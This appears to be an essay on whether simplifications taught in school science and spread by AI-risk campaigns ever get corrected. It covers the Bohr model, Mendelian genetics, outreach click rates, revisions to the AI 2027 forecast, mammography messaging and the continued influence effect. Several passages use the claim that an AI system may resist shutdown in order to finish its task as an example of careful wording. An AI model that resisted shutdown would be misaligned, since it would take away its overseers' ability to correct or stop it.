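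Newsroom America described the report as claiming that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two". That credits AI with the whole speed-up. If AI caused just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.45 times its old level. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.45 to 1.9, so the correction is small, but it retracts part of the claim.

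The Indian Express also summarises one finding as "No bottlenecks", but it quotes METR as saying only that the investigators "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks". The summary is a distortion, because failing to find a bottleneck doesn't establish that there isn't one. Outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

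The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compresses the report further to "We are running out of time." (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He immediately adds that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, and that companies could choose to stop. The message doesn't need correcting when it includes these caveats, but someone who shares only the quoted sentence leaves them out.

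### How an omission can still mislead

A commenter on Kastens and Chayes's post tests his earth science students before the course begins. Practically all of them say that a car is fairly safe in a lightning storm because of its rubber tyres. In fact, the metal body protects people by carrying the current around them. "You're fairly safe in a car" is true, but it leaves out the reason, and people supply their own. Someone who thinks the tyres protect them might also feel safe on a motorbike.

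"AI may resist shutdown" has a similar gap. It passes the test, because a fuller account would only add that a system might do this to finish its task. But listeners who have to guess the reason may well assume a survival instinct, the same mistake stated outright in the advert that says AI "wants to stay alive". "AI may resist shutdown so that it can finish its task" includes the missing reason.

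A poster made for the campaign group PauseAI left out the main point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is that it could do a very wide range of tasks. The poster contrasted an AI that learns chess by playing it with an AGI that invents a chess AI and uses it as a tool. An AGI might well do that, but one person who saw the poster took it to mean that an AGI *is* an AI that makes a chess AI.

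A campaigner can't fill every gap, but she can find out which ones people fill wrongly by showing a draft to a few strangers and asking them to explain it back. If most of them describe an AI with a survival instinct, the draft needs the extra clause, even if every word in it is true. If she sees their answers and still runs the advert unchanged, it is hard to say she has merely left something out.

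## Do school pupils get the correction?

Critics of the classroom analogy tend to assume that a later teacher corrects what pupils first learned. Jeffrey and Corless, in *Teaching Linear Algebra with and to Computers*, write that we happily teach children "you cannot take 3 from 2" because we are confident that someone will introduce them to negative numbers later.

For negative numbers, that confidence seems justified. *Two teams that cancel* (2026) analyses a teaching sequence that runs from Grade 5 to Grade 7, when pupils are roughly ten to thirteen and school is still compulsory in most countries. One exercise deals directly with the old rule. Pupils represent +2 as two positive units and then have to take away five positive units. They must first add three "zero pairs", each made of one positive and one negative unit, which leave the total unchanged. They can then remove five positive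 units, leaving three negative ones, so the answer is −3.

Some pupils do take literally the old rule that you can't subtract a larger number from a smaller one. They say that +2 minus +5 is impossible, or they answer 3. It isn't clear that they got the idea from a teacher, because they could also have learned it from sharing out sweets.

Jeffrey and Corless are less relaxed about their own university students. Linear algebra courses often teach a way of solving simultaneous equations that leaves out "pivoting", which means reordering the equations so that the computer doesn't divide by a tiny number. They call this omission a useful lie-to-children. It does no harm in exercises with small whole numbers, but consider this pair:

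10⁻²⁰x + y = 1
x + y = 2

The true values of x and y are both very close to 1, but a computer that keeps 16 digits and doesn't reorder the equations gets y = 1 and x = 0. An engineer might take the simple method straight into a job, where nobody is responsible for teaching her to reorder them. Jeffrey, Corless and their colleagues at the University of Western Ontario therefore began teaching engineers this step, called pivoting, while the course for mathematicians stayed more traditional.

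They also cite a canoeing book that recommends teaching the backstroke first, because flustered paddlers go back to the stroke they know best. If people do the same with ideas, even students who hear both lessons could go back to the first.

### How many pupils stay for the better atom

In England, pupils are much less likely to get the correction to the planetary model of the atom than the one about negative numbers. They take exams called GCSEs at 16, and most can then drop science. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Structure of the atom* (2025), a handout for ages 14 to 16, says that electrons orbit the nucleus in shells. It calls this a "simple planetary model" and leaves more complex models to "post-16 study".

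*Provisional entries for GCSE, AS and A level* (2026), from England's exams regulator Ofqual, makes it possible to estimate how many pupils continue. Most pupils who took A-levels in summer 2026 had taken their GCSEs in 2024, so the table compares those two years.

| Subject | Pupils taking it at GCSE, 2024 | A-level entries, 2026 | Share continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 647,000 | 68,860 | 10.6% |
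| Chemistry | 638,000 | 61,910 | 9.7% |
| Physics | 638,000 | 42,765 | 6.7% |

(The GCSE column adds pupils who took the separate subject to those who took combined science. Ofqual counts combined science twice because it is worth two GCSEs, so the table halves it.)

The shares are approximate because the figures are provisional, a few candidates are older or younger than the rest, and some teenagers study science for other qualifications. But the conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. Even if nobody took both subjects, at least 86% of England's 732,335 18-year-olds in 2026 entered neither chemistry nor physics at A-level.

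In a GCSE class of 30, about three pupils will go on to A-level chemistry and two to physics, and some will take both. The handout's statement that "we will use more complex models" is therefore true for only a few of them. The others at least learn that the model is simple, so the falsehood is partly transparent. But "more complex" is a rather weak warning, because it suggests that a later teacher will add to the orbits, when she will have to remove them.

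Exam boards can avoid some of the problem through their wording. AQA's *4.1 Atomic structure and the periodic table*, part of a GCSE specification, says that electrons "occupy" energy levels or shells. A pupil who learned only this would have an incomplete but not false idea of the atom. However, a diagram showing electrons on circles would probably still lead her to think that they orbit the nucleus.

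### Whether students give up the Bohr model

The later lesson doesn't help much if students go on thinking in the old way. Helmut Fischler and Michael Lichtfeldt argued in 1992 that teachers should avoid the Bohr model when they cover hydrogen, because it stops students from learning the quantum model. They tested a course without the Bohr model in 11 secondary-school classes and compared these with 14 classes on a more standard course.

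They asked about 100 students from each group why atoms are stable. On the new course, 68% mentioned the uncertainty principle, compared with 7% on the standard course. The principle implies that squeezing an electron closer to the nucleus gives it more energy of motion, which keeps the atom from collapsing.

McKagan, Perkins and Wieman find this unconvincing in *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it* (2007). Fischler and Lichtfeldt didn't describe the standard course, so any other difference between the courses could explain the gap. Fischler and Lichtfeldt also reported satisfactory or complete "conceptual change" in 67% of their own students and 2% of the others, but didn't explain how they had judged it. The question about stability probably favoured students whose course had taught that particular answer.

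The ideal experiment would compare a course that includes the Bohr model with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. McKagan and colleagues couldn't run it because nobody teaching modern physics at the University of Colorado would agree to drop the model. They asked instead whether most students on a course that includes the Bohr model can end up with the quantum model.

Over four semesters, the researchers analysed 591 exam answers from a course for engineering students. Students had to describe a hydrogen atom in its lowest state, including how to think about the electron's distance from the nucleus. The question didn't mention models, so that students would use whichever came naturally.

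In the first two semesters, 23% and 29% of students described only a Bohr atom. The lecturers had taught the early models, spent about five weeks on waves and the Schrödinger equation, and then returned to the atom without saying much about how the new model related to the old ones. McKagan and colleagues suspect that many students saw the quantum atom as just another application of the equation. After the lecturers began comparing the models explicitly, 13% to 16% of students described only a Bohr atom, and 76% to 80% used the quantum model.

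A different lecturer taught the last two semesters, and the exams had fewer long questions, so the curriculum may not explain all of the improvement. The scoring was also generous. One student who drew a cloud of probability and wrote about an "orbiting electron" counted as using both models. But two earlier courses that contrasted the models had similar results. In a German secondary school, 77% of students drew a quantum atom at the end of the course, as did 99% on a Greek course for teachers.

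So the correction can take hold in most students, provided the teacher says what it replaces. Nobody in these studies checked what the students believed years later. Without the ideal experiment, we also can't tell whether they would have learned the quantum model faster if they had never seen the rings.

If A-level chemistry pupils did about as well as the Colorado students, which is only a guess, six to eight of every 100 pupils who take GCSE chemistry would describe a quantum atom at the end of their A-level.

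### Beliefs that pupils bring with them

Much of the research on stubborn misconceptions concerns ideas that children form before they are taught the subject. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge whether 200 statements were true, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth".

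The students averaged 3.3 seconds on the first kind and 3.8 on the second. They were also less accurate on the second kind in all ten subjects. On evolution, they got 47% of those statements right, slightly worse than guessing, so some of them may never have accepted the scientific theory. Scientific American describes a larger version of the experiment with 150 students.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite an earlier experiment in which even biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. As children, they had presumably thought that plants weren't alive.

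This is good evidence that people can learn a correction without erasing what they believed before. But it doesn't test lies-to-children, because nobody teaches children that the Sun goes round the Earth as a step towards teaching them the truth. In Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*, Shtulman himself describes these as concepts that children have when they enter the classroom. In Shtulman and Young's *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, people take longer to agree that bubbles have weight than that bricks do, but a teacher probably never told them that bubbles were weightless.

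A few of the statements are harder to classify. One is "Humans are descended from chimpanzees", which counts as part of a naive theory in the experiment. A child probably wouldn't think of that unaided, so it may be what she remembers of a lesson or a museum poster. Another is that 1/17 is greater than 1/9. Students who believe this are applying what they correctly learned about whole numbers, so even true lessons can lead to false beliefs.

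### Genetics courses that start with Mendel

Genetics is a better test because the misleading impression plausibly comes from the teaching. Introductory courses usually begin with Gregor Mendel's peas, in which one gene appears to determine whether a pea is yellow or green. But most human traits depend on many genes and on the environment. Radick (2020), in *Making sense of Mendelian genes*, argues that starting with Mendel helps sustain the idea that genes simply make people's characteristics, long after thoughtful biologists rejected it.

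A small trial at the University of Leeds in autumn 2013 supports him to some extent. Twenty-eight humanities students took a short course that emphasised how genes and environment interact as an organism develops. By the end, they believed less strongly that genes determine what people are like. Another 28 students took the university's standard course, which started with Mendel, and on average their views didn't change.

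But the students on the standard course were biologists who had 33 lectures, while the humanities students were volunteers who had ten lectures and received £100. Any of these differences could have affected the result. A fairer trial would use ordinary biology classes for both versions. BSCS's *Honoring the Complexity of Genetics*, an American project with Radick as a partner, planned to try new materials in undergraduate classes in autumn 2022.

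Newer evidence is mixed. *Addressing Ethnicity in the Design and Evaluation of an Educational Intervention* covers 112 students on medical and pharmacology courses at the University of Nottingham, 81% of whom had studied biology to age 18. Almost half gave the wrong answer when asked whether single-gene diseases are more common than diseases caused by many genes. People who had met mostly single-gene examples would be expected to make this mistake, but the question is a little ambiguous because there are thousands of different single-gene diseases, most of them rare.

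The same students mostly rejected the broader idea that genes are destiny. On four of the six statements meant to detect this belief, most gave answers inconsistent with it. In *History, philosophy, and science education*, a reviewer of a book by Kostas Kampourakis also doubts that the studies cited in the book establish how common the belief is. So lessons about peas may give students a mistaken sense of what is typical without making them believe that genes control everything.

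### Inaccurate stepping stones

Learning progressions, such as the one that takes pupils through a "vital force", are a more careful version of trusting that somebody will correct the pupil later. Researchers order the ideas in them based on studies of how pupils come to understand the subject.

Duncan and Rivet defended inaccurate stepping stones in a *Science* essay about new American science standards. In the passages quoted on Kastens and Chayes's blog, they acknowledge that curriculum developers are reluctant to put wrong ideas into standards and that teachers worry about teaching them. They still want standards to set such ideas as goals and to explain why each is useful.

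A simplification wouldn't pass this test just by being familiar. Evidence that the Bohr model helps pupils reach the next idea would have to come from something like the experiment that nobody at Colorado would agree to.

The test also barely covers pupils who leave early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning about the rings first raises the share of A-level pupils who understand orbitals from 60% to 80%. Of 100 GCSE pupils, about ten will take A-level chemistry, so two more of them will understand orbitals. The other 90 don't get that benefit, so teaching them the rings needs a different justification. Early leaving hardly matters for negative numbers, because almost all pupils stay long enough to be taught the next step.

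### What justifies teaching the pupils who leave

A GCSE teacher who draws electrons on rings can't be confident that anyone will correct the picture for her class. If the falsehood is permissible only when a correction follows, she has wronged about 27 of her 30 pupils, the ones who never hear it. Few people would accept that, so something other than the correction must justify what she told those pupils, and it may justify what she told the others too.

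Pupils choose their A-levels without knowing much about what is wrong with the atom they learned, and schools often admit only those with good grades. This weakens the argument that the correction only has to be available and that the 27 chose to stop. If availability were enough, a campaign could also meet the standard with a page of caveats that hardly anyone reads.

More plausibly, the teacher's reasons already apply to a pupil who leaves before the correction. The electron rings help her see why sodium reacts with chlorine, which is the kind of partial understanding that Bhakthavatsalam defends, and she is unlikely ever to make a decision that depends on an electron's path. McKagan and colleagues report that Taber would stick to the Bohr model in secondary schools because a full quantum account isn't appropriate there, a reason that doesn't involve a later lesson.

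These reasons are weaker for genetics. About nine in ten English pupils stop studying biology at 16, and some of them will eventually buy a genetic test. Someone who thinks one gene usually causes one disease could mistake a slightly raised risk for a diagnosis. Teachers should explain during the GCSE course that most diseases aren't caused by a single gene, since most pupils probably won't have another chance to learn it.

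The enrolment figures weaken the objection that pupils hear a correction and voters don't, because most pupils never hear the correction about the atom either. But they also make the analogy less useful to a campaigner who excuses a false advert by relying on a future lesson. Teaching the 27 pupils the simplification is excusable because they are better off with it even if nobody ever corrects it. The campaigner would have to show that her viewers are also better off with the false advert, even if it is never corrected, and that no accurate advert of the same length would have served them as well.

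## Do campaign audiences get the correction?

A school knows how many pupils stay for the next course, but a campaign often doesn't know who saw its advert, let alone what those people heard afterwards. A viewer could get the correction by following a link to fuller material, hearing from the campaign again, seeing it in the news, or talking to a friend who knows more. Researchers have measured parts of this, mostly by counting clicks, visits and subscriptions, but someone who opens a page may not read it.

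### What fits into the first contact

A campaign needs none of these routes if its first message already contains the careful version. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study with 20 friends and relatives and 80 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about the risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

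Wilson's design can't establish that short readings can shift public opinion, though he thinks his results confirm it. He describes no control group. He asked people to rate how much their views had changed straight after reading and describes no follow-up, so their concern may have faded within a week. Some participants were his friends, who may have wanted to please him. The others were paid to read the text, whereas a campaign's viewers can leave whenever they like.

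One of Wilson's texts describes an AI system that is designing a nuclear power plant and would try to avoid being turned off, "not because it wants to live, but to succeed at its assigned goal". This is the careful version of the advert that says AI "wants to stay alive", and it shows that a campaigner with three minutes can give the claim and the correction together. The text raised concern the least of the four, by 1.24 points on Wilson's scale, compared with 1.88 for a story about gradually losing control. But the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant, so they are poor evidence that accuracy reduces support for a campaign.

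Longer formats have room for more caveats, but people stop partway through. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superintelligent AI within a few years. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, or about nine and a half minutes a view. The average view covered 29% of the video. We can't tell from an average where people stopped, but a caveat near the end probably reached far fewer people than the opening did. 80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who is watching and whether the videos change what they do.

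### Following a link

A thirty-second advert can't hold many caveats, so its makers may put them on a website and show the address. To work out what share of viewers this corrects, we need to know how many saw the address and how many visited the site.

*Leveraging Social Media to Promote Evidence-Based Continuing Medical Education* reports both how many physicians the messages reached and how many clicks they produced. Emails produced 5.4 clicks per 1,000 recipients, tweets 6.9 and unpaid Facebook posts 11.9 (though the Facebook figure comes from only 43 clicks). Rates also varied by topic, from 2.7 for hepatitis C screening to 7.6 for the most popular subject. Although physicians have a professional reason to follow links about medicine, they didn't click about 99% of the time.

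Adverts for a course on AI risk had a similar click rate. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports what BlueDot Impact, which runs the course, paid for adverts on several sites. Dividing one price by another gives the click rates below.

| | LinkedIn | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 times the advert appeared | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Appearances per application | about 10,000 | about 415,000 |
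| Share of applications that BlueDot accepted | 33% | 40% |

One person may see the same advert several times, so the share of people who applied is higher than the table suggests. Tracking is also unreliable. BlueDot Impact points out that somebody can click on an advert, remember the course, and apply weeks later through another link. A course that runs for months is a big commitment, so many more people would presumably read a page of caveats than apply. But BlueDot aimed its adverts mainly at people who already worked in technology, who should be easier to interest than the average voter.

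Links to the original research can do badly even when plenty of people are talking about it. In *Social Media for the Dissemination of Cochrane Child Health Evidence*, the staff of a medical research group promoted 61 studies through social media and a blog. More than 2,200 Twitter users mentioned the studies, but the median study got three clicks through the group's own links. (Some readers may have found the studies another way.)

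People could also search for the fuller story without being given a link. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) recorded which websites a national sample of 2,525 Americans visited in the weeks around the election. People went to Google within thirty seconds, as one of their next three pages, after 2% of visits to untrustworthy news sites and 4% of visits to ordinary news sites. Very few seem to have immediately checked what they had just read, though some may have searched later.

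The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably the most ambitious fuller version of a simplified message in AI risk outreach. MIRI built a page for each chapter, with answers to common questions and long discussions of details that weren't essential to the book. MIRI gives no figures on the site for how many readers use it. Since the supplement mainly adds to the book, a reader who never opens it misses detail and replies to objections, but doesn't necessarily believe anything the supplement retracts.

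One anecdote suggests that even professional readers can miss supplementary material. The critic Clara Collier objected in a review that today's AI systems learn from human writing and so may absorb human values. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* that three chapters of the supplement had already covered this point exhaustively, and he thought the book had covered it too. But Collier may have read the answer and found it unconvincing, and another commenter in the same discussion called her review "incisive".

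### Hearing from the campaign again

A campaign can contact people again only if they have subscribed or left an address. The *AI 2027* video brought 80,000 Hours about 197,000 new subscribers, or one for every 45 views. That is a strong result by YouTube's standards, but the channel still can't count on reaching most of the video's viewers again. YouTube does recommend videos to people who haven't subscribed. The channel's next long video got 2.7 million views, but nobody outside YouTube can tell how many came from people who had seen the *AI 2027* video.

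Mailing lists are more dependable. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the campaign group ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its list. About a quarter are in Britain, and they have sent over 10,000 emails to lawmakers and journalists. If each sender wrote only one email, about a fifth of the British subscribers have written.

A campaign comes closest to a school with the people it can contact again. People who write to a politician at ControlAI's suggestion are on its list, so it could send them a correction, even before asking them to write. The same goes for anyone who gives an email address when signing a petition. A campaigner therefore has little excuse for leaving these people uncorrected, but a better one for voters who saw the advert, remembered it when they voted and never gave an email address.

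Courses offer the most repeated contact, but people drop out of them too. In Jones's retrospective, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% finished a project. BlueDot had chosen these participants from among its applicants. At the LinkedIn prices, the advert had to appear about 45,000 times for each person still attending in session eight, assuming that recruits from LinkedIn attended as often as everyone else.

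Those who stayed learned a good deal, and most of the participants BlueDot interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. But Jones also says that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, which he blames mostly on a weak second session. So even after weeks of contact, participants may miss the part that campaigners care about most, unless somebody has planned the session that covers it.

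*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) is the best-known attempt to compare AI safety videos. It multiplies a video's views by its length and the share of it that people watch, then adjusts for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the rater agrees with that message. Good channels score 150 to 300 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. This measure doesn't show how often the same person comes back.

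The scores are based on rough inputs, generally including an assumption that people watch 33% of a video when its creator hadn't supplied data. One creator replied that people watched an average of 12% of his most viewed podcasts, and that with correct figures his short videos should have scored 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch accepted some corrections and disputed others.

But even if every number were right, counting viewer-minutes would not distinguish a lesson from an advert. Three hundred viewer-minutes could be one person watching for five hours, with time to hear an idea, misunderstand it and hear it again, or 600 people watching for thirty seconds each. Abramovitch and Chen's comparison uses an extreme case of the second kind, a Super Bowl advert that reached 120 million Americans for half a minute.

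### News coverage

News media can reach people who never subscribe to anything, but a correction has to reach the same people who saw the original message. Guess and colleagues estimate that 44.3% of American adults visited an untrustworthy news site during their study. Only 42% of those visitors also read anything on one of the four main fact-checking sites.

People who read fact-checks don't necessarily read the one that corrects a false article they have read. Of the 111 people in the study who had read a false article with a matching fact-check, only three (2.7%) had read that fact-check. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%, but even 8% is low.

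This finding may not apply to campaigns, for two reasons. First, the study counted visits to fact-checking websites, so it would have missed a correction that somebody saw on television. Second, the fact-checks came from different publishers than the false articles. A newspaper that prints its own correction has a better chance of reaching the readers it misled, but it has to notice the error first. For instance, METR corrected its chart in March 2026, but a newspaper that had quoted an old figure months earlier may not have known it had changed.

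Newer work is somewhat more encouraging. Moore and Dahlke (2023) found that Americans visited fewer untrustworthy sites around the 2020 election than in 2016, even though the researchers checked against a list more than three times as long. That reduces the number of people who need a fact-check, but it doesn't show whether those who still need one get it.

Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied the belief that fraud decided the 2020 election, using surveys and browsing data from around the 2020 and 2022 elections. They found that few people's online reading is heavily one-sided. Even Trump's supporters changed their views about fraud claims when randomly chosen to see fact-checks. The researchers also don't think a shortage of accurate information explains why the belief persists. If they are right, a campaign can't assume its audience has received a correction just because accurate articles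 are easy to find.

### Friends who know more

A conversation is probably the best way to pass on a correction, because the listener can ask questions. Wilson describes many such conversations with friends and family, some of whom asked why AI would turn malicious if it is just a machine with no desires. He found that explaining how a system could resist being switched off in order to finish a task often helped. But this is one enthusiast's recollection, and most people who see an advert don't have a friend who can explain this to them.

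Recommendations seem to bring people to courses. In August 2024, more than 1,100 people applied for BlueDot Impact's AI governance course, and only about 15% of those accepted came through paid marketing. The rest came through channels that include referrals but also BlueDot's own unpaid publicity.

Friends who pass on links are less reliable guides, because they often haven't opened the links themselves. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links. In about 75% of cases, people shared the link without clicking on it first. They did this more with political content, particularly when it agreed with their views.

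Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere before posting it, so the share who hadn't read it may be lower than 75%. Still, a caveat in the fourth paragraph will reach few people if most of those forwarding the article have seen only the headline. In Penn State's account of the research, Sundar suggests that users may feel that people in their network have already vetted what they share. If so, a headline could gain credibility as it spreads, even among people who never open the article and see the caveats.

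Campaigners therefore need the headline and the short blurb under it to be accurate on their own. "AI may resist shutdown so that it can finish its task" fits in a headline, and anyone who forwards the article unread will still pass on why AI might resist.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a useful case because they have since revised their forecasts in public, moving their dates later around the end of 2025 and earlier again in spring 2026.

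The title was already a simplification when the scenario came out. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%) were somewhat later. Both can be true, because a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen later. The authors added a note about this to the scenario's website in November 2025, seven months after publication, so it can only have helped people who visited after that.

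Most of the audience encountered the scenario somewhere other than its website. The 80,000 Hours video had 8.9 million views, a BBC World Service video did unusually well for the BBC, and one by a YouTuber called Mithuna got about eight times her usual audience. Kokotajlo and his colleagues can edit their website, but they can't add a note to any of these videos. Those viewers would have to learn of the revisions through the BBC, YouTube or the news. The Guardian reported the later dates in January 2026, so some people did hear about the first revision.

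Even if 80,000 Hours told all 197,000 of its new subscribers about a revision, and all of them paid attention, they would equal only about 2% of the number of views. Comparing the total audiences of the scenario and its revisions wouldn't show whether the video's viewers heard the correction, because a million people could read about a revision without any of them having watched the video. Somebody would have to ask the viewers what date they think the authors now expect.

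The two revisions also show how hearing only one correction can leave a person more mistaken than hearing none. Someone who heard "2027" in April 2025 and then read in January that the authors expected it to take longer may have concluded that they were backing down. If she missed the next revision, she now thinks the authors are less worried than they are. Someone who missed both revisions may, by luck, be closer to their current view.

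A campaigner can avoid much of this by choosing wording that stays true when the forecast changes. "The authors think AI could become dangerous within several years, and they are unsure exactly when" would have needed no correction whichever way the forecast moved. It is a duller title than *AI 2027*, and 80,000 Hours thinks the topic itself was probably a major reason for the video's success. But forecasters who put a year in a title should expect to revise it, and most people who remember the year won't check for updates.

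### The chance of ever hearing the correction

People have many chances to hear a correction, so a low chance on each occasion need not mean that they never hear it. Suppose that each later contact has probability p of delivering the correction and that a person has n such contacts. She misses it on one occasion with probability 1 − p and on all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the contacts are independent. Her chance of hearing it at least once is therefore:

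1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two values of p come from the physicians' click rates and apply to contacts that only link to the correction. The third, 10%, is an assumption for messages that state the correction outright, which people need only read. The numbers of contacts are also assumptions.

| Chance per contact (p) | 1 contact | 5 contacts | 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% (link in an email) | 0.5% | 2.7% | 10% |
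| 1.19% (link in a Facebook post) | 1.2% | 5.8% | 21% |
| 10% (assumed, correction in the message) | 10% | 41% | 88% |

If the correction is behind a link in an email, a person would need to receive about 128 such emails to have an even chance of seeing it. Campaigns would reach many more people by putting the correction in the message itself, even if only one recipient in ten read it.

The figures in the last column are too high, though, because contacts aren't independent. Suppose one viewer in five reads half of the campaign's messages and the other four read none. The average chance of reading a given message is still 10%. But after 20 messages, practically all of the first group and none of the second have seen the correction, so the campaign has reached 20% of its audience instead of 88%. If the average stays the same, differences between people always lower the share reached.

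Real audiences do differ like this. In the browsing data from Guess and colleagues, 42% of people who had visited untrustworthy sites had also read a fact-check, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. This is probably because some people read a lot of political news of every sort and others read hardly any. If so, further contacts would go mostly to the heavy readers, who have already had several chances to see the correction.

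Contacts can also fail for the same reason. If a newspaper doesn't report a correction, all its readers miss it. Friends who follow the same accounts may all have seen the same headline, so asking a second friend adds less than the formula predicts.

The formula counts contacts over a lifetime, but only contacts before a decision can help with that decision. If someone signs a petition the evening she sees the advert, n is zero, so she has no chance of hearing the correction before she signs.

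### Decades of messages about mammography

Health campaigns have told women for decades that mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer) saves lives. This is an easier test for campaigners than AI risk, because women have had years of further contact with doctors, leaflets and news stories from which they could have heard the correction. A later lesson would also only have to add the number of deaths prevented, which the message omits, because trials support the claim that screening prevents some deaths from breast cancer.

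In 2009, Gerd Gigerenzer, Jutta Mata and Ronald Frank published a survey of 10,228 people in nine European countries. They asked women how many fewer breast cancer deaths there would be among 1,000 women screened regularly over ten years than among 1,000 unscreened women. The choices were 0, 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200. The researchers counted 1 as correct because trials suggested that screening cuts deaths from about five in 1,000 to four.

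Only 1.5% of the women chose the correct number, while 31% said they didn't know and 61% chose a number at least ten times too high. Women aged 50 to 69, whom screening programmes invite, weren't much better informed than everyone else.

How far the women overestimated the benefit depends partly on which estimate one accepts. In 2012, an independent panel in Britain concluded that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent about 43 deaths from breast cancer, or 4.3 per 1,000. The panel's figure covers a longer period than the survey question, but it means that women who answered 10 may not have been so far wrong. Even by that figure, about half of the women in the survey gave an answer more than ten times too high.

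Further contact didn't seem to help. Women who often consulted doctors or health pamphlets overestimated the benefit of screening slightly more than those who didn't. The correlations were tiny, and worried women may simply see more doctors, so this doesn't show that the doctors misled anyone. But it does suggest a weakness in relying on later contacts to supply the correction, because a pamphlet that only repeats that screening saves lives still leaves out the size of the benefit.

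A 2015 review by Tammy Hoffmann and Chris Del Mar found a similar pattern in medicine more broadly. It covered 35 studies of what patients expect from treatments, tests and screening. Most participants overestimated the benefit for 22 of the 34 outcomes where the studies allowed a comparison.

None of these surveys followed the same women over time, so some may have heard the right number and forgotten it. And a woman can reasonably choose screening without knowing the number, if any reduction in risk is enough for her. But the slogan leaves out a harm of screening. The British panel estimated that for each death screening prevents, about three women are treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them, or roughly 13 in every 1,000 invited. A woman who thinks that screening prevents 50 deaths per 1,000 will probably accept that risk without much thought, but she might want to think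 it over if she knew that the number is about four.

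## What corrections and advance warnings do to belief and trust

People can receive a correction and still believe much of the original message. Campaigners need to know how well late corrections work, and whether a warning in the first message could have the same effect without their having to reach people again.

For decades, the makers of Listerine claimed that the mouthwash helped prevent colds. American regulators ordered them to correct this in their own advertising, and between 1978 and 1980 they spent about $10 million on adverts that included a short retraction. Even so, 42% of Listerine users still thought the company was promoting it as an effective cold remedy, and 57% said its supposed medicinal effects were a key reason for buying it, compared with 15% of people who bought a competing product.

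Some of these customers probably never noticed the retraction. Researchers can rule that out in experiments by showing everyone the correction.

### The warehouse fire

The continued influence effect is the tendency of a false claim to go on shaping people's reasoning after they have read and accepted its correction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* and *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describe the usual experiment, which runs like this:

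1. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements, one after another, about a fire in a warehouse.
2. An early statement blames flammable liquids that somebody had stored carelessly.
3. One group later reads that flammable liquids did not cause the fire. A second group never gets this correction, and a third never reads about the liquids at all.
4. Everyone answers questions such as "what could have caused the explosions?", and the researchers count the answers that rely on the liquids.

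The corrected group typically relies on the liquids less than the uncorrected group, but more than the group that never read about them. People still rely on the liquids even when they remember the correction.

One explanation is that a bare retraction leaves the event unexplained. The reader knows there were explosions but no longer has a cause for them, so she goes back to the one she had. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) tested this and found that giving people another cause for an unexplained event worked significantly better than a denial, even one backed by unusually strong evidence. But *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* notes that another cause usually reduces the misinformation's influence without ending it.

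This suggests how to correct the advert that says AI "wants to stay alive". A viewer who accepts the denial "AI has no survival instinct" no longer knows why an AI system would resist being switched off. "It would resist because it can't finish its task once it is off" gives her another explanation. Mentioning the old claim in the correction probably also helps, since *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that such reminders reduced the influence of misinformation. The physics lecturers at Colorado also got better results once they explicitly compared the old and new models.

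### How much of the falsehood survives

A researcher can measure two things by comparing three groups. Let M be the average belief in the false claim among people who read only the claim, C the average among those who also read the correction, and N the average among those who read neither.

- correction effect = M − C
- persistence = C − N
- share of the damage repaired = (M − C) / (M − N)

Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, M is 7, C is 4 and N is 2. The correction effect is 3 and the persistence is 2, so the correction removed 60% of the falsehood's effect. Someone could truthfully report either that the correction worked or that the falsehood still affected belief afterwards.

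Researchers have had nearly the same argument about science misinformation. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result came from pooling the correction and persistence effects. Chan and Albarracin had made the persistence effect negative and averaged the two. In the invented example, that gives (3 − 2)/2, or 0.5, which looks small even though the correction repaired more than half the damage. A pooled result of zero would mean that the correction had repaired exactly half.

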